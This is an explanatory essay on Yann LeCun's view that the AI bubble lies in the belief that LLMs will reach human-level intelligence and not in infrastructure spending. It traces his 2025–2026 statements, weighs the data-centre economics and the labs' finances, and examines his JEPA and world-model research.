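# Yann LeCun's claim that the AI bubble lies in beliefs about large language models, not in infrastructure

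## What did LeCun say about an AI bubble, and where?

In November 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that the money going into AI software and data centres would not be wasted, because so many people would want to use AI models. He saw a bubble instead in the belief that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, will develop into machines with human-level intelligence.

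LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. James Manyika recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that they won it for research on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and was its chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) interpreted the announcement of his departure as a sign of a basic disagreement over how to reach human-level AI. He then founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which works on an alternative to language models. Both jobs are relevant to judging his claims, because through 2025 he worked for one of the largest buyers of AI infrastructure, and in 2026 he chaired a company that raises money on the premise that the rest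 of the industry has chosen the wrong method.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. To write a reply, the model predicts one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. *Training* is the computation used to build a model, including preliminary experiments. *Inference* is the computation used each time the finished model answers a user or carries out a task. A company pays for training whenever it builds a new model, while inference costs grow with the number of users and the number of tokens in each answer. *Infrastructure* means the data centres, chips, power and networks used for both training and inference.

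*Scaling* means improving a model with more data, more computation and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) without changing the basic method. LeCun uses *human-level AI* to mean a machine with a person's general abilities, including understanding the physical world and solving new problems.

In a *financial bubble*, asset prices or investment are well above what future earnings can support, and buyers keep buying because they expect further gains. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble* gives a similar definition and names over-optimistic growth forecasts as one cause, citing the dot-com boom. The bubble LeCun describes is a widely held expectation about what LLMs will become, which he believes is false, rather than an inflated price. "Belief bubble" is a convenient label for this, but he doesn't use the term.

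### Before London: DeepSeek and a podcast

In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek upset the stock market with AI models that it had apparently built very cheaply. It said one of them, DeepSeek-V3, had cost $6 million to develop. Shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell sharply on 27 January. Investors feared that if a good model cost so little to train, the industry had ordered far too many chips.

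LeCun replied on Threads, Meta's social network, in a post that Capacity's *Meta's AI chief* quoted. He called the sell-off the result of a "major misunderstanding". "Much of those billions are going into infrastructure for inference, not training," he wrote. Serving assistants to billions of people takes a lot of computation, and he expected each answer to cost more once the systems could also handle video, reasoning and large-scale memory. By this reasoning, most of the demand for chips would remain even if training a model became cheap. He left open "whether users will be willing to pay enough (directly or not)" to cover the cost of building and running it all.

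Global Advisors, a consultancy that collects quotations, quotes LeCun as writing in the same days that "Most of the infrastructure cost for AI is for inference", a slightly stronger claim than "much". He gave no figures for either version. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was planning to spend more than $60 billion on AI, according to Best of AI's *Meta's chief AI scientist says market reaction to DeepSeek was 'woefully unjustified.'* (2025), which condenses a Business Insider report of 30 January.

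In January LeCun had written about chips and customers. In March 2025, on the Big Technology Podcast, he discussed investment together with the question of human-level AI. He told the host, Alex Kantrowitz, that LLMs were reaching diminishing returns and that the field needed a new paradigm. Kantrowitz then listed recent funding rounds, including $6.6 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and $3.5 billion for its rival Anthropic. He suggested that there was a real problem if that money was going into a method near its limits.

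LeCun began his reply by flatly denying that scaling up LLMs would produce human-level AI. But he said that most of the investment, at least Meta's, was in infrastructure for inference. Meta planned to have one billion users of its assistant by the end of the year, through smart glasses, a standalone app and other routes, and would need computation to serve them. He considered the infrastructure a good investment because people would use it even if no new paradigm arrived within three years. He added that data centres take so long to build that companies have to start early, and that a company with the cash could not risk staying out.

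Kantrowitz pressed him. Meta was betting on consumers, but much of the industry's investment depended on businesses paying, and Kantrowitz said only 10 to 20 per cent of corporate trials reached production. LeCun conceded much of this. He said the hard part had always been getting from an impressive demonstration to a reliable product, citing self-driving cars, IBM's failed attempt to sell its Watson system to hospitals, and the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs built from hand-written rules that found only a narrow market. In these cases, AI investment went wrong for reasons other than a belief in human-level machines, which fits poorly with his confidence about the data centres.

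He also warned investors that it was probably unwise to put money into a company on the promise that more data and a few tricks would produce human-level AI, or to give billions to a tiny start-up that claimed to have found the secret. He thought a new kind of system might become practical in three to five years, which he said roughly matched the schedule of the investment.

### The London answer, 6 November 2025

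LeCun made the claim most fully eight months later, at the Financial Times's Future of AI Summit in London. He sat on a panel with five fellow winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering: Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia. Madhumita Murgia, the newspaper's AI editor, had already asked Huang about a bubble and the others about valuations, and Dally had said he saw no bubble. She then noted that LeCun was both a researcher and a company employee, and asked him whether he believed that "this is all justified" or whether the field was "reaching an end here" and needed a new path.

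In the transcript that The Singju Post published, LeCun first says that in several respects "we're not in a bubble". He then says that there is one in some other respect, "but it's totally different".

LeCun defended the investment on two grounds. First, he said that LLMs are the dominant paradigm and that developers still have many applications to build on them. He said this work "justifies all the investment that is done on the software side" and the investment in infrastructure too. Second, he said that "in that sense, the investment is not wasted" because serving everybody will take an enormous amount of computation once they all have wearable devices with assistants in them.

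LeCun did see a bubble in "the idea somehow that the current paradigm of LLM will be pushed" as far as human-level intelligence, which he did not believe would happen. He said the field needed a few breakthroughs first, and pointed out that no robot was nearly as smart as a cat. "We're missing something big still," he said, a line that The Decoder, a trade publication, also reported from the event. He argued that more infrastructure, data and investment would not provide what was missing, because how to reach the next generation of AI was "actually a scientific question".

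LeCun's claim about investment is a forecast about customers, and it depends on people using an assistant all day on devices that most did not own in November 2025. His claim about human-level AI is a forecast about research, and his observation that no robot today matches a cat is weak evidence for it. A believer in scaling could accept that observation and still expect the gap to close. LeCun has a technical argument for why it will not close on the present path, but he did not set it out in London.

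He also made a broader claim about investment in London than he had before. In March he had spoken of most of the investment, chiefly that of Meta and a few other very large companies. In London he spoke of "all the investment", named no company, and did not distinguish between chips for serving users and chips for training the next model. He left out the condition he had attached in January, that users must be willing to pay enough.

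FT Live's list of chapters for the video, reproduced in Video Highlight's *The Minds of Modern AI*, places his answer under the question of whether tech valuations are justified. He did not answer that question, and he said nothing about share prices, profits, or the debt that companies take on to build data centres. The machines are "not wasted" if somebody uses them, but they can still lose money for investors, as a railway can even when its trains are full. So his London answer does not rule out a financial bubble in the usual sense, although it is easy to hear "we're not in a bubble" that way.

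### Brooklyn, New York and Brown

Later that month LeCun debated Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, at Pioneer Works, a cultural centre in Brooklyn. AIToolly's *Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's Dr. Adam Brown to Discuss AI's Future* (2025) carried the announcement on 16 November. The event was part of the Scientific Controversies series, and Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds* describes it as a conversation about what LLMs can and cannot do and whether machines are close to thinking as people do. Janna Levin, the centre's founding director of sciences, moderated. Brown defended the existing approach and saw no sign that improvement was levelling off. According to The Decoder, LeCun granted that LLMs are useful tools with a superhuman store of textual knowledge, but maintained that predicting text could not give them an understanding of physical reality.

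His shortest statement of the two-part view dates from the same month. In *Behind the AI bubble, another tech revolution could be brewing*, a Financial Times column, Tett (2025) quotes him as saying that "LLMs are great, they're useful, we should invest in them", but that "they are not a path to human-level intelligence". He added that the next revolution would require a step back. He was now recommending investment in LLMs themselves, whereas in January he had defended only the infrastructure that runs them.

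After LeCun left Meta, the emphasis changed, and the money now appears as part of what the companies stand to lose. In January 2026 he gave an interview to Cade Metz of The New York Times, which NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) lists under 26 January. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes Metz's summary that the industry "will eventually hit a dead end" after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. That wording is Metz's, so it is only weak evidence of what LeCun himself said.

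LeCun made the claim himself on 1 April 2026, in the Lemley Family Leadership Lecture at Brown University in Rhode Island. One of his slides read, in red capitals, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs," according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that there were "literally hundreds of billions invested in an industry" that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and adding, "It's complete BS."

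That is hard to reconcile with his remarks in London in November, when he said the investment was justified whether or not human-level AI arrived. At Brown, he said investors were relying on a belief he considered false. The two remarks are compatible if he meant different investments, for instance Meta's data centres in one case and the funding of companies such as OpenAI in the other. The March podcast gives that reading some support, but he did not make the distinction at either event. By April he also had a competing product to promote, since AMI Labs had recently raised more than $1 billion. In June 2026 he went further and warned of a "big bubble explosion" in an interview with CNBC. The Next Web, reporting the interview, remarked that he was "also selling the alternative".

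### How the claim travelled

Headlines shortened LeCun's London answer to "not a bubble", leaving out his objection. In May 2026 a fuller version circulated on social media and on sites that republish each other's articles. One such article, *Yann LeCun argues LLMs will drive real-world applications, but not human-level thinking*, was dated 18 May and reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. According to the article, LeCun argues that LLMs will justify the billions going into chips and data centres, and that the bubble is in "the belief that these models can think like humans". The article also describes him as Meta's chief AI scientist, a post he had left months earlier.

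This was probably the November panel in circulation again. Of his statements between January 2025 and April 2026, only the London answer says that the infrastructure is not a bubble and that the belief is. The old job title fits that date but is weak evidence, because *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI*, an online summary of the Brown lecture, gives him the same title in April 2026, when he was already executive chairman of AMI Labs. Dates can be wrong too. Global Advisors places the January 2025 fall in Nvidia's shares in 2024.

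The May wording also changes the claim. In London, LeCun was talking about a level of ability, which a machine might reach without thinking as people do. A reader who believes he meant humanlike thought will look for the wrong evidence against him. He also said that the investment was not wasted "in that sense", but the retelling dropped this qualification and defended infrastructure spending without reservation. Another version, Value the Markets' *Yann LeCun's Perspective on AI Models*, turned his view into investment advice. On the podcast in March 2025, he had given investors the narrower advice to be wary of any company that promises human-level AI from scaling alone.

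## Does demand for running AI models justify the data centres?

LeCun's economic case, put together from his remarks of January, March and November 2025, has three premises:

1. Most of the spending on infrastructure is for inference.
2. A billion or more people will use AI every day.
3. They will do so even if LLMs never reach human-level intelligence.

From these he concluded that the investment is not wasted. In London he also made the stronger claim that the uses of LLMs justify it. "Justified" can mean only that the chips are in use, or that customers pay enough to cover running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. It can also mean that customers pay enough to cover both the running costs and the cost of construction before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

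In an invented example, a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and writes it off over five years, which costs it $2 billion a year. Running the centre costs another $0.5 billion a year. Customers keep every chip busy and pay $2 billion a year. Revenue is four times the running costs, but the owner still loses $0.5 billion a year. The owner should keep the centre open anyway, because closing it would save $0.5 billion in running costs and give up $2 billion in revenue. Busy chips are therefore poor evidence that building the centre was a good idea.

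In real data centres, running costs are an even smaller part of the total. According to *The finances of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner who spread the upfront cost over five years would need about $8.5 billion a year in revenue to break even, but only $0.9 billion to justify keeping the machines on. Buildings last longer than chips, so the true break-even figure is somewhat lower.

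Interest adds further to the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic is leasing for five years. Most of the debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, because the supplier, Broadcom, has promised to absorb much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders who are repaid last and have no such promise get 8.5 per cent. If the owner of the hypothetical $10 billion centre had borrowed the whole sum at 5.75 per cent, its first-year loss would more than double.

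### How much of the computation is inference?

The best public figures are for OpenAI, the best-known LLM company. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development and about $2 billion on inference. It estimated that only roughly $500 million of the larger sum went into the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. These estimates for OpenAI contradict what LeCun wrote in January 2025, that most of the infrastructure cost was for inference.

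The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch thought this was probably less than OpenAI's own inference bill, and even twice that bill would be less than the research spending.

The share of computation used for inference then grew, which is more consistent with LeCun's claim. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computation was split roughly evenly between inference and other uses in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. All of that addition is inference, so including it would bring the inference share to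 about 60 per cent. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but Epoch AI doesn't give a split for that spending.

LeCun was mainly talking about Meta, and his premise fits Meta better, partly because of its recommender systems, though he didn't give that reason. These models, which choose posts and advertisements, used about half of Meta's AI computation in mid-2025, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch. Much of that computation is inference, because the models run whenever somebody opens Instagram, but it is unrelated to assistants in smart glasses. Late in 2025 Meta shifted its priorities towards building frontier models, which probably lowered the recommender systems' share.

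Google says that about half of its machine-learning computation goes to its cloud business, which serves Gemini to companies and rents chips to outsiders. Microsoft also rents out computing capacity, and OpenAI did its training, research and inference for 2024 in Microsoft's data centres. Customers pay the same rent whether they use the capacity to train a model or to answer questions, so the split between training and inference matters less to Google and Microsoft than whether their customers can keep paying.

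The split between inference and research spending matters more for the specialist labs. Current customers can justify spending on inference, but research spending is a bet that the next model will be good enough to earn the money back. LeCun's argument about demand doesn't cover that bet. He could reply that much the same chips can do both jobs, so a lab that gave up on better models could use its research machines to serve customers. That would work only if there were enough paying customers to use the extra capacity.

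### Who uses AI, and who pays for it?

LeCun's forecast of a billion users looks sound, at least if it doesn't require daily use. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, by Epoch's count. But much of the use is light. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16 per cent use it daily. Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

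Anthropic, whose finances became public when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, gets most of its revenue from a fairly small number of heavy users. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September. Together they supplied 74 per cent of revenue, with the rest coming from some 40 million smaller customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports only 950 such large customers a year earlier. In 2026 the demand that strained the supply of chips came largely from companies using LLMs for programming and for agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. LeCun had instead pictured consumers talking to their glasses all day.

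Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its computing costs. Kanchwala gives the figures for 2025 in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, and Tully gives those for the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter revenue can be calculated from Sacra's ratio and Epoch's report of nearly $10 billion in computing costs.

| Period | Revenue | Computation and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computation |
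|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion | $0.63 |
| 2026, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| 2026, third quarter | about $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | $1.72 |

This is better evidence for LeCun than any count of users. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so its bill includes whatever the chips' owners charge towards building the data centres. It also includes research and training. By the second quarter of 2026, customers were paying Anthropic twice this bill for LLMs as they are, without waiting for human-level AI. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the weaker third quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computation.

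This revenue warrants caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of the year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its rules. And it has promised to spend far more than it earns. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment, and Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses what it has reserved. This is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

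Whether customers keep paying for AI depends partly on how much they benefit from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. A company may reasonably use a tool before it can measure the benefit, but it can't keep increasing its spending indefinitely on that basis.

LeCun's third premise, that people will use AI whether or not it reaches human level, has held up well so far. But the growth in demand depended on better models. Epoch links the surge of 2026 to programming and agents, which companies bought once the models were good enough. Demand can therefore hold up even if LLMs never reach human level, but it can still suffer if they stop improving much earlier. LeCun told CNBC in June 2026 that "we're not going to have generalized reliable agentic systems" without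 world models, the alternative his company is developing. Agents can earn money without being general or fully reliable, but his economic argument now relies on products whose prospects he doubts.

### The bill for the infrastructure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026, their plans for the year had grown to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026): about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

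The four companies' capital spending in 2026 alone would cost them almost $150 billion a year if written off over five years. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, and OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February. The comparison is crude because some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI, buildings last longer than five years, and the two labs are not the only source of income. Epoch's best guess is that the five largest developers of frontier models, including the labs inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI used the rest. Meta, for example, can recover its spending through better advertising without selling subscriptions.

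Still, spending has outgrown the money that made these companies look safe. LeCun said in March 2025 that a company with the cash could not risk staying out. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The Next Web reported in October, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than they took in.

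The chips are in use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that record spending was not buying enough computation to meet demand, and Epoch found in May that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30 per cent during the year. Rising rents help owners recover their construction costs. But a chip bought in 2026 has to earn money until about 2031, and a shortage in its first year does not show whether it will.

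### The June 2026 interview

LeCun gave a much gloomier account of the industry's finances in a June 2026 interview with CNBC at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *The 'godfather of AI' called xAI a failure* quotes him at length. He said that prices were going up and that the cost of running the models was falling, "but not nearly fast enough". In his view, all the labs were losing money and investors were in effect paying for most people's use. He thought this could not last very long, and predicted "a big bubble explosion" unless the labs raised their prices or cut their costs.

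LeCun also called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "kind of a failure". He said that its founding team had left or been fired, and that Musk found it very difficult to hire good researchers because of how he had treated the previous ones. LeCun didn't expect xAI to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier.

LeCun's stake in AMI Labs gave him an interest in saying this, but The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that while a crash could send more money to his kind of research, it could also cool the whole market, including the part that funds him. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had himself recently called the cost of AI a "huge issue".

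Anthropic's accounts, which LeCun couldn't have seen in June, support only part of what he said. The company did lose money. Nolan reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, and Sacra's nine-month total of $1.26 billion implies a further loss of $567 million in the third quarter. But Anthropic made $1.6 billion in the first half before counting staff pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, so investors were not paying for customers' use of Claude in that period.

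His description fits OpenAI better. The company took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to WinBuzzer's *Yann LeCun Warns AI Labs Face Cost-Driven Bubble Risk* (2026). Four such quarters would cover less than half of the $50 billion it plans to spend on computation this year. If inference still takes about half of that budget, revenue at that rate would roughly pay for inference, and investors would have to fund research, staff and everything else. Many of the billion users may still cost more than they bring in, with bigger customers making up the difference.

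LeCun's complaint that costs are falling too slowly is surprising given the measured rates. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. Rates differ a good deal between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder one, though even the slower rate would be remarkable in most industries.

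But these figures measure the cost of a fixed result, and customers change what they ask for. The total bill is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens each task takes and the cost of each token. Suppose the cost of last year's work falls 13-fold, and a programmer who used to ask for single functions now has an agent write and test whole programs. If the new work would have cost 20 times as much as the old at last year's prices, the programmer's bill still rises to about one and a half times what it was.

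Many customers also switch to the strongest model as soon as it appears, so they never get the full saving on the older one. Much of the 13-fold fall comes from small new models matching large old ones, which doesn't help customers who always want the best. The gain from hardware and software is smaller. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power ran about 1.8 times as many agents.

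Axios calls the outcome a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern, since the company spent more on computation in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Labs benefit as long as customers pay for the extra use. Rapidly falling costs also create a risk that LeCun didn't mention. If rivals can soon offer the same ability for a thirteenth of the cost, a lab has very little time to earn back what it spent developing it.

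### xAI's rented data centres

The interview, like the Brown lecture, seems to contradict what LeCun said in London. The same reading could reconcile them, namely that in 2025 he was defending owners of infrastructure such as Meta, which had billions of users and other income, while in June 2026 he was criticising labs that sell their services below cost. His condition of January 2025, that users must pay enough, is also compatible with both views. His London remark that LLM applications justify "all the investment" is harder to reconcile with the interview, because that has to include investment in the labs.

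xAI is a good test of this reading because it owns infrastructure and is also, in LeCun's opinion, a failed lab. It built two very large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. LeCun said that Musk rents out this "huge infrastructure" "because that's the only way he can recoup the cost." Google pays SpaceX around $920 million a month, according to The Next Web. Epoch reports that Anthropic has taken the whole of Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

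So there was demand for the chips even though the lab that bought them had fallen behind, much as LeCun's 2025 argument implies. The rent may even cover their cost. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity provided the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the same efficiency, Colossus 1 would need about a third of a gigawatt, and a centre of that size costs some $12 billion at Epoch's typical price. Anthropic's rent could cover that in a year or two, even after subtracting the share that pays for part of Colossus 2. But SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter.

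The rent is less secure than its size suggests. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus, says that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Epoch also thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant. Today's high rents are a poor guide to what that tenant would pay, because Epoch considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the shortage. SpaceX is depending on the same labs that LeCun warned could be caught in a "big bubble explosion".

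## Why does LeCun think LLMs will fall short, and what has happened since?

LeCun has two main technical arguments against LLMs, one about the data they learn from and one about what they learn to predict. He made both to Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025. The second also explains the design of the system he wants to build instead.

### How much can a model learn from text?

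LeCun began with a typical LLM, which learns from about 30 trillion tokens at roughly three bytes each:

30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or about 10¹⁴

By his estimate, a person reading twelve hours a day would need some 400,000 years to get through that much text. He then took a four-year-old child who has been awake for 16,000 hours, and whose optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second:

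16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So the child has seen about as much data as the LLM has read. He said babies need only about a tenth of that to learn that objects fall and that hidden objects still exist. He concluded that text alone is too poor a source for human-level AI.

The weak point in this comparison is that it counts raw bytes, which don't measure useful information. By this method, a child who stares at a wall for ten minutes takes in 1.2 billion bytes, as much as a couple of thousand books, but learns almost nothing. Writers have already condensed what they know, while one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. LeCun could reply that a learner needs this repetition to discover regularities such as gravity. Even if that is true, the byte count doesn't tell us how much there is to learn.

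LeCun's own research shows that volume of data is not enough. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote at Meta, describes a model trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. The model is good at recognising movements, but it does not match a four-year-old's overall abilities. LeCun's point about efficiency holds up better. He noted that people learn to drive in twenty or thirty hours because they already know how the world works.

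### Why is video harder to predict than text?

An LLM chooses from a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. At each step it gives every token a probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so it can make a prediction even when several tokens could come next.

A model can't list a probability for every possible video frame. A small frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, can take about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ different forms. LeCun told Kantrowitz that nobody knows a useful way to represent probabilities over so many possibilities. Most of the detail also isn't worth predicting. If someone lets go of a pen standing upright on a table, an observer can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A model that has to produce one picture of the outcome must either guess a direction or blur all the possible outcomes together.

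This argument is weaker than it seems. A page of text also has far too many possible versions to list, and LLMs get around this by predicting one token at a time. Video generators likewise build one plausible result without listing the others. Kantrowitz showed LeCun a generated clip of a man on a chair kicking his legs fairly convincingly, though in another clip a haystack emerged from the bonnet of a parked car. LeCun said that developers had collected a great deal of footage of people, and that more data of this kind compensates for a lack of understanding. His better point is that drawing the pen's fall is wasteful if a system only has to predict that it will fall.

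### How does JEPA avoid the problem?

LeCun's alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). It predicts a *representation* of the missing input, a list of numbers that summarises it, instead of the input itself. In V-JEPA 2, training works like this:

1. Hide parts of a video. Call the partial video *x* and the full one *y*.
2. An encoder, *E*, turns the partial video into a representation.
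3. A second encoder, *Ē*, does the same for the full video.
4. A predictor, *P*, takes the representation of the partial video and the positions of the hidden parts, *m*, and predicts the representation of those parts.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the distance between the prediction and the target:

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, counted only over the hidden parts. The loss doesn't require the representation to record each blade of grass in a field, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict.

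The model could also leave out everything, with both encoders giving the same output for every video. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. Assran and colleagues prevent it by making the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first, and by never adjusting the second encoder directly to reduce the loss. More recently, LeCun has used another method, which adds a term to the loss that forces the representations of different inputs to spread out. Even so, a few training runs collapse.

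A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. To turn V-JEPA 2 into one, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The robot plans by comparing predicted outcomes with a picture of the goal:

choose the actions *a* that minimise ‖P(a, s, E(now)) − E(goal)‖₁

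Here *s* is the arm's current position. The program samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best ones, samples again near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes one move, takes another picture and plans again. Each move took 16 seconds of computation.

### What could V-JEPA 2 do?

The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, running each task ten times per lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

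| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to plan in the same way. It needed four minutes per move and never completed a pick-and-place task, which supports LeCun's point that predicting pixels takes a lot of computation. But they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a team that specialised in it might do better.

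These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but still a long way from the planning LeCun says LLMs lack. For pick-and-place, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. As plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

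### The October 2026 paper

LeCun's newest evidence concerns text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study a conjecture that, as they grow, models of text and models of images come to represent the world in the same way. They prove a version of it for JEPAs under idealised conditions, mainly that each model learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two descriptions of one photograph. An LLM instead learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author's style as well as a subject.

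To measure alignment, they use 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they use a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a text model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two sets. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, or nearly two shared neighbours out of ten. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 0.154, and chance would give 0.01. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, Cadot (2026) quotes an AI influencer who said LeCun had been right.

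The most informative comparison is with a model of the same size that learned from the same texts by predicting the next token. It scored only 0.111, so the training method matters. The JEPA's win over Qwen is harder to interpret because two of the three descriptions of each image came from an image captioning system built on a model that had learned from paired images and text. In a smaller test without those captions, the JEPA's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

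Alignment between two models shows that they treat the same situations as similar, not that either can reason, plan or write. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared alignment with test scores for 21 language models. Alignment correlated strongly (0.73) with scores on school science questions but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. Balestriero and LeCun's proof also excludes JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun needs for a world model.

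### AMI Labs

AMI Labs is meant to turn this research into working systems. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The investment is large for a company without an established product but only about 2 per cent of what OpenAI plans to spend on computation in 2026. The company's name comes from LeCun's programme at Meta. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he said that AMI systems should learn world models from sensory input, remember, plan and reason. They should also be safe by design, whereas developers make LLMs safe by fine-tuning them afterwards.

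### Can LLMs solve new problems?

On the podcast, LeCun called an LLM "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability" and said it could not invent solutions to new problems. He said that reasoning requires searching through possible solutions, and that LLMs have no mechanism for this. Developers can make a model write many answers and have another system pick one, but he compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random.

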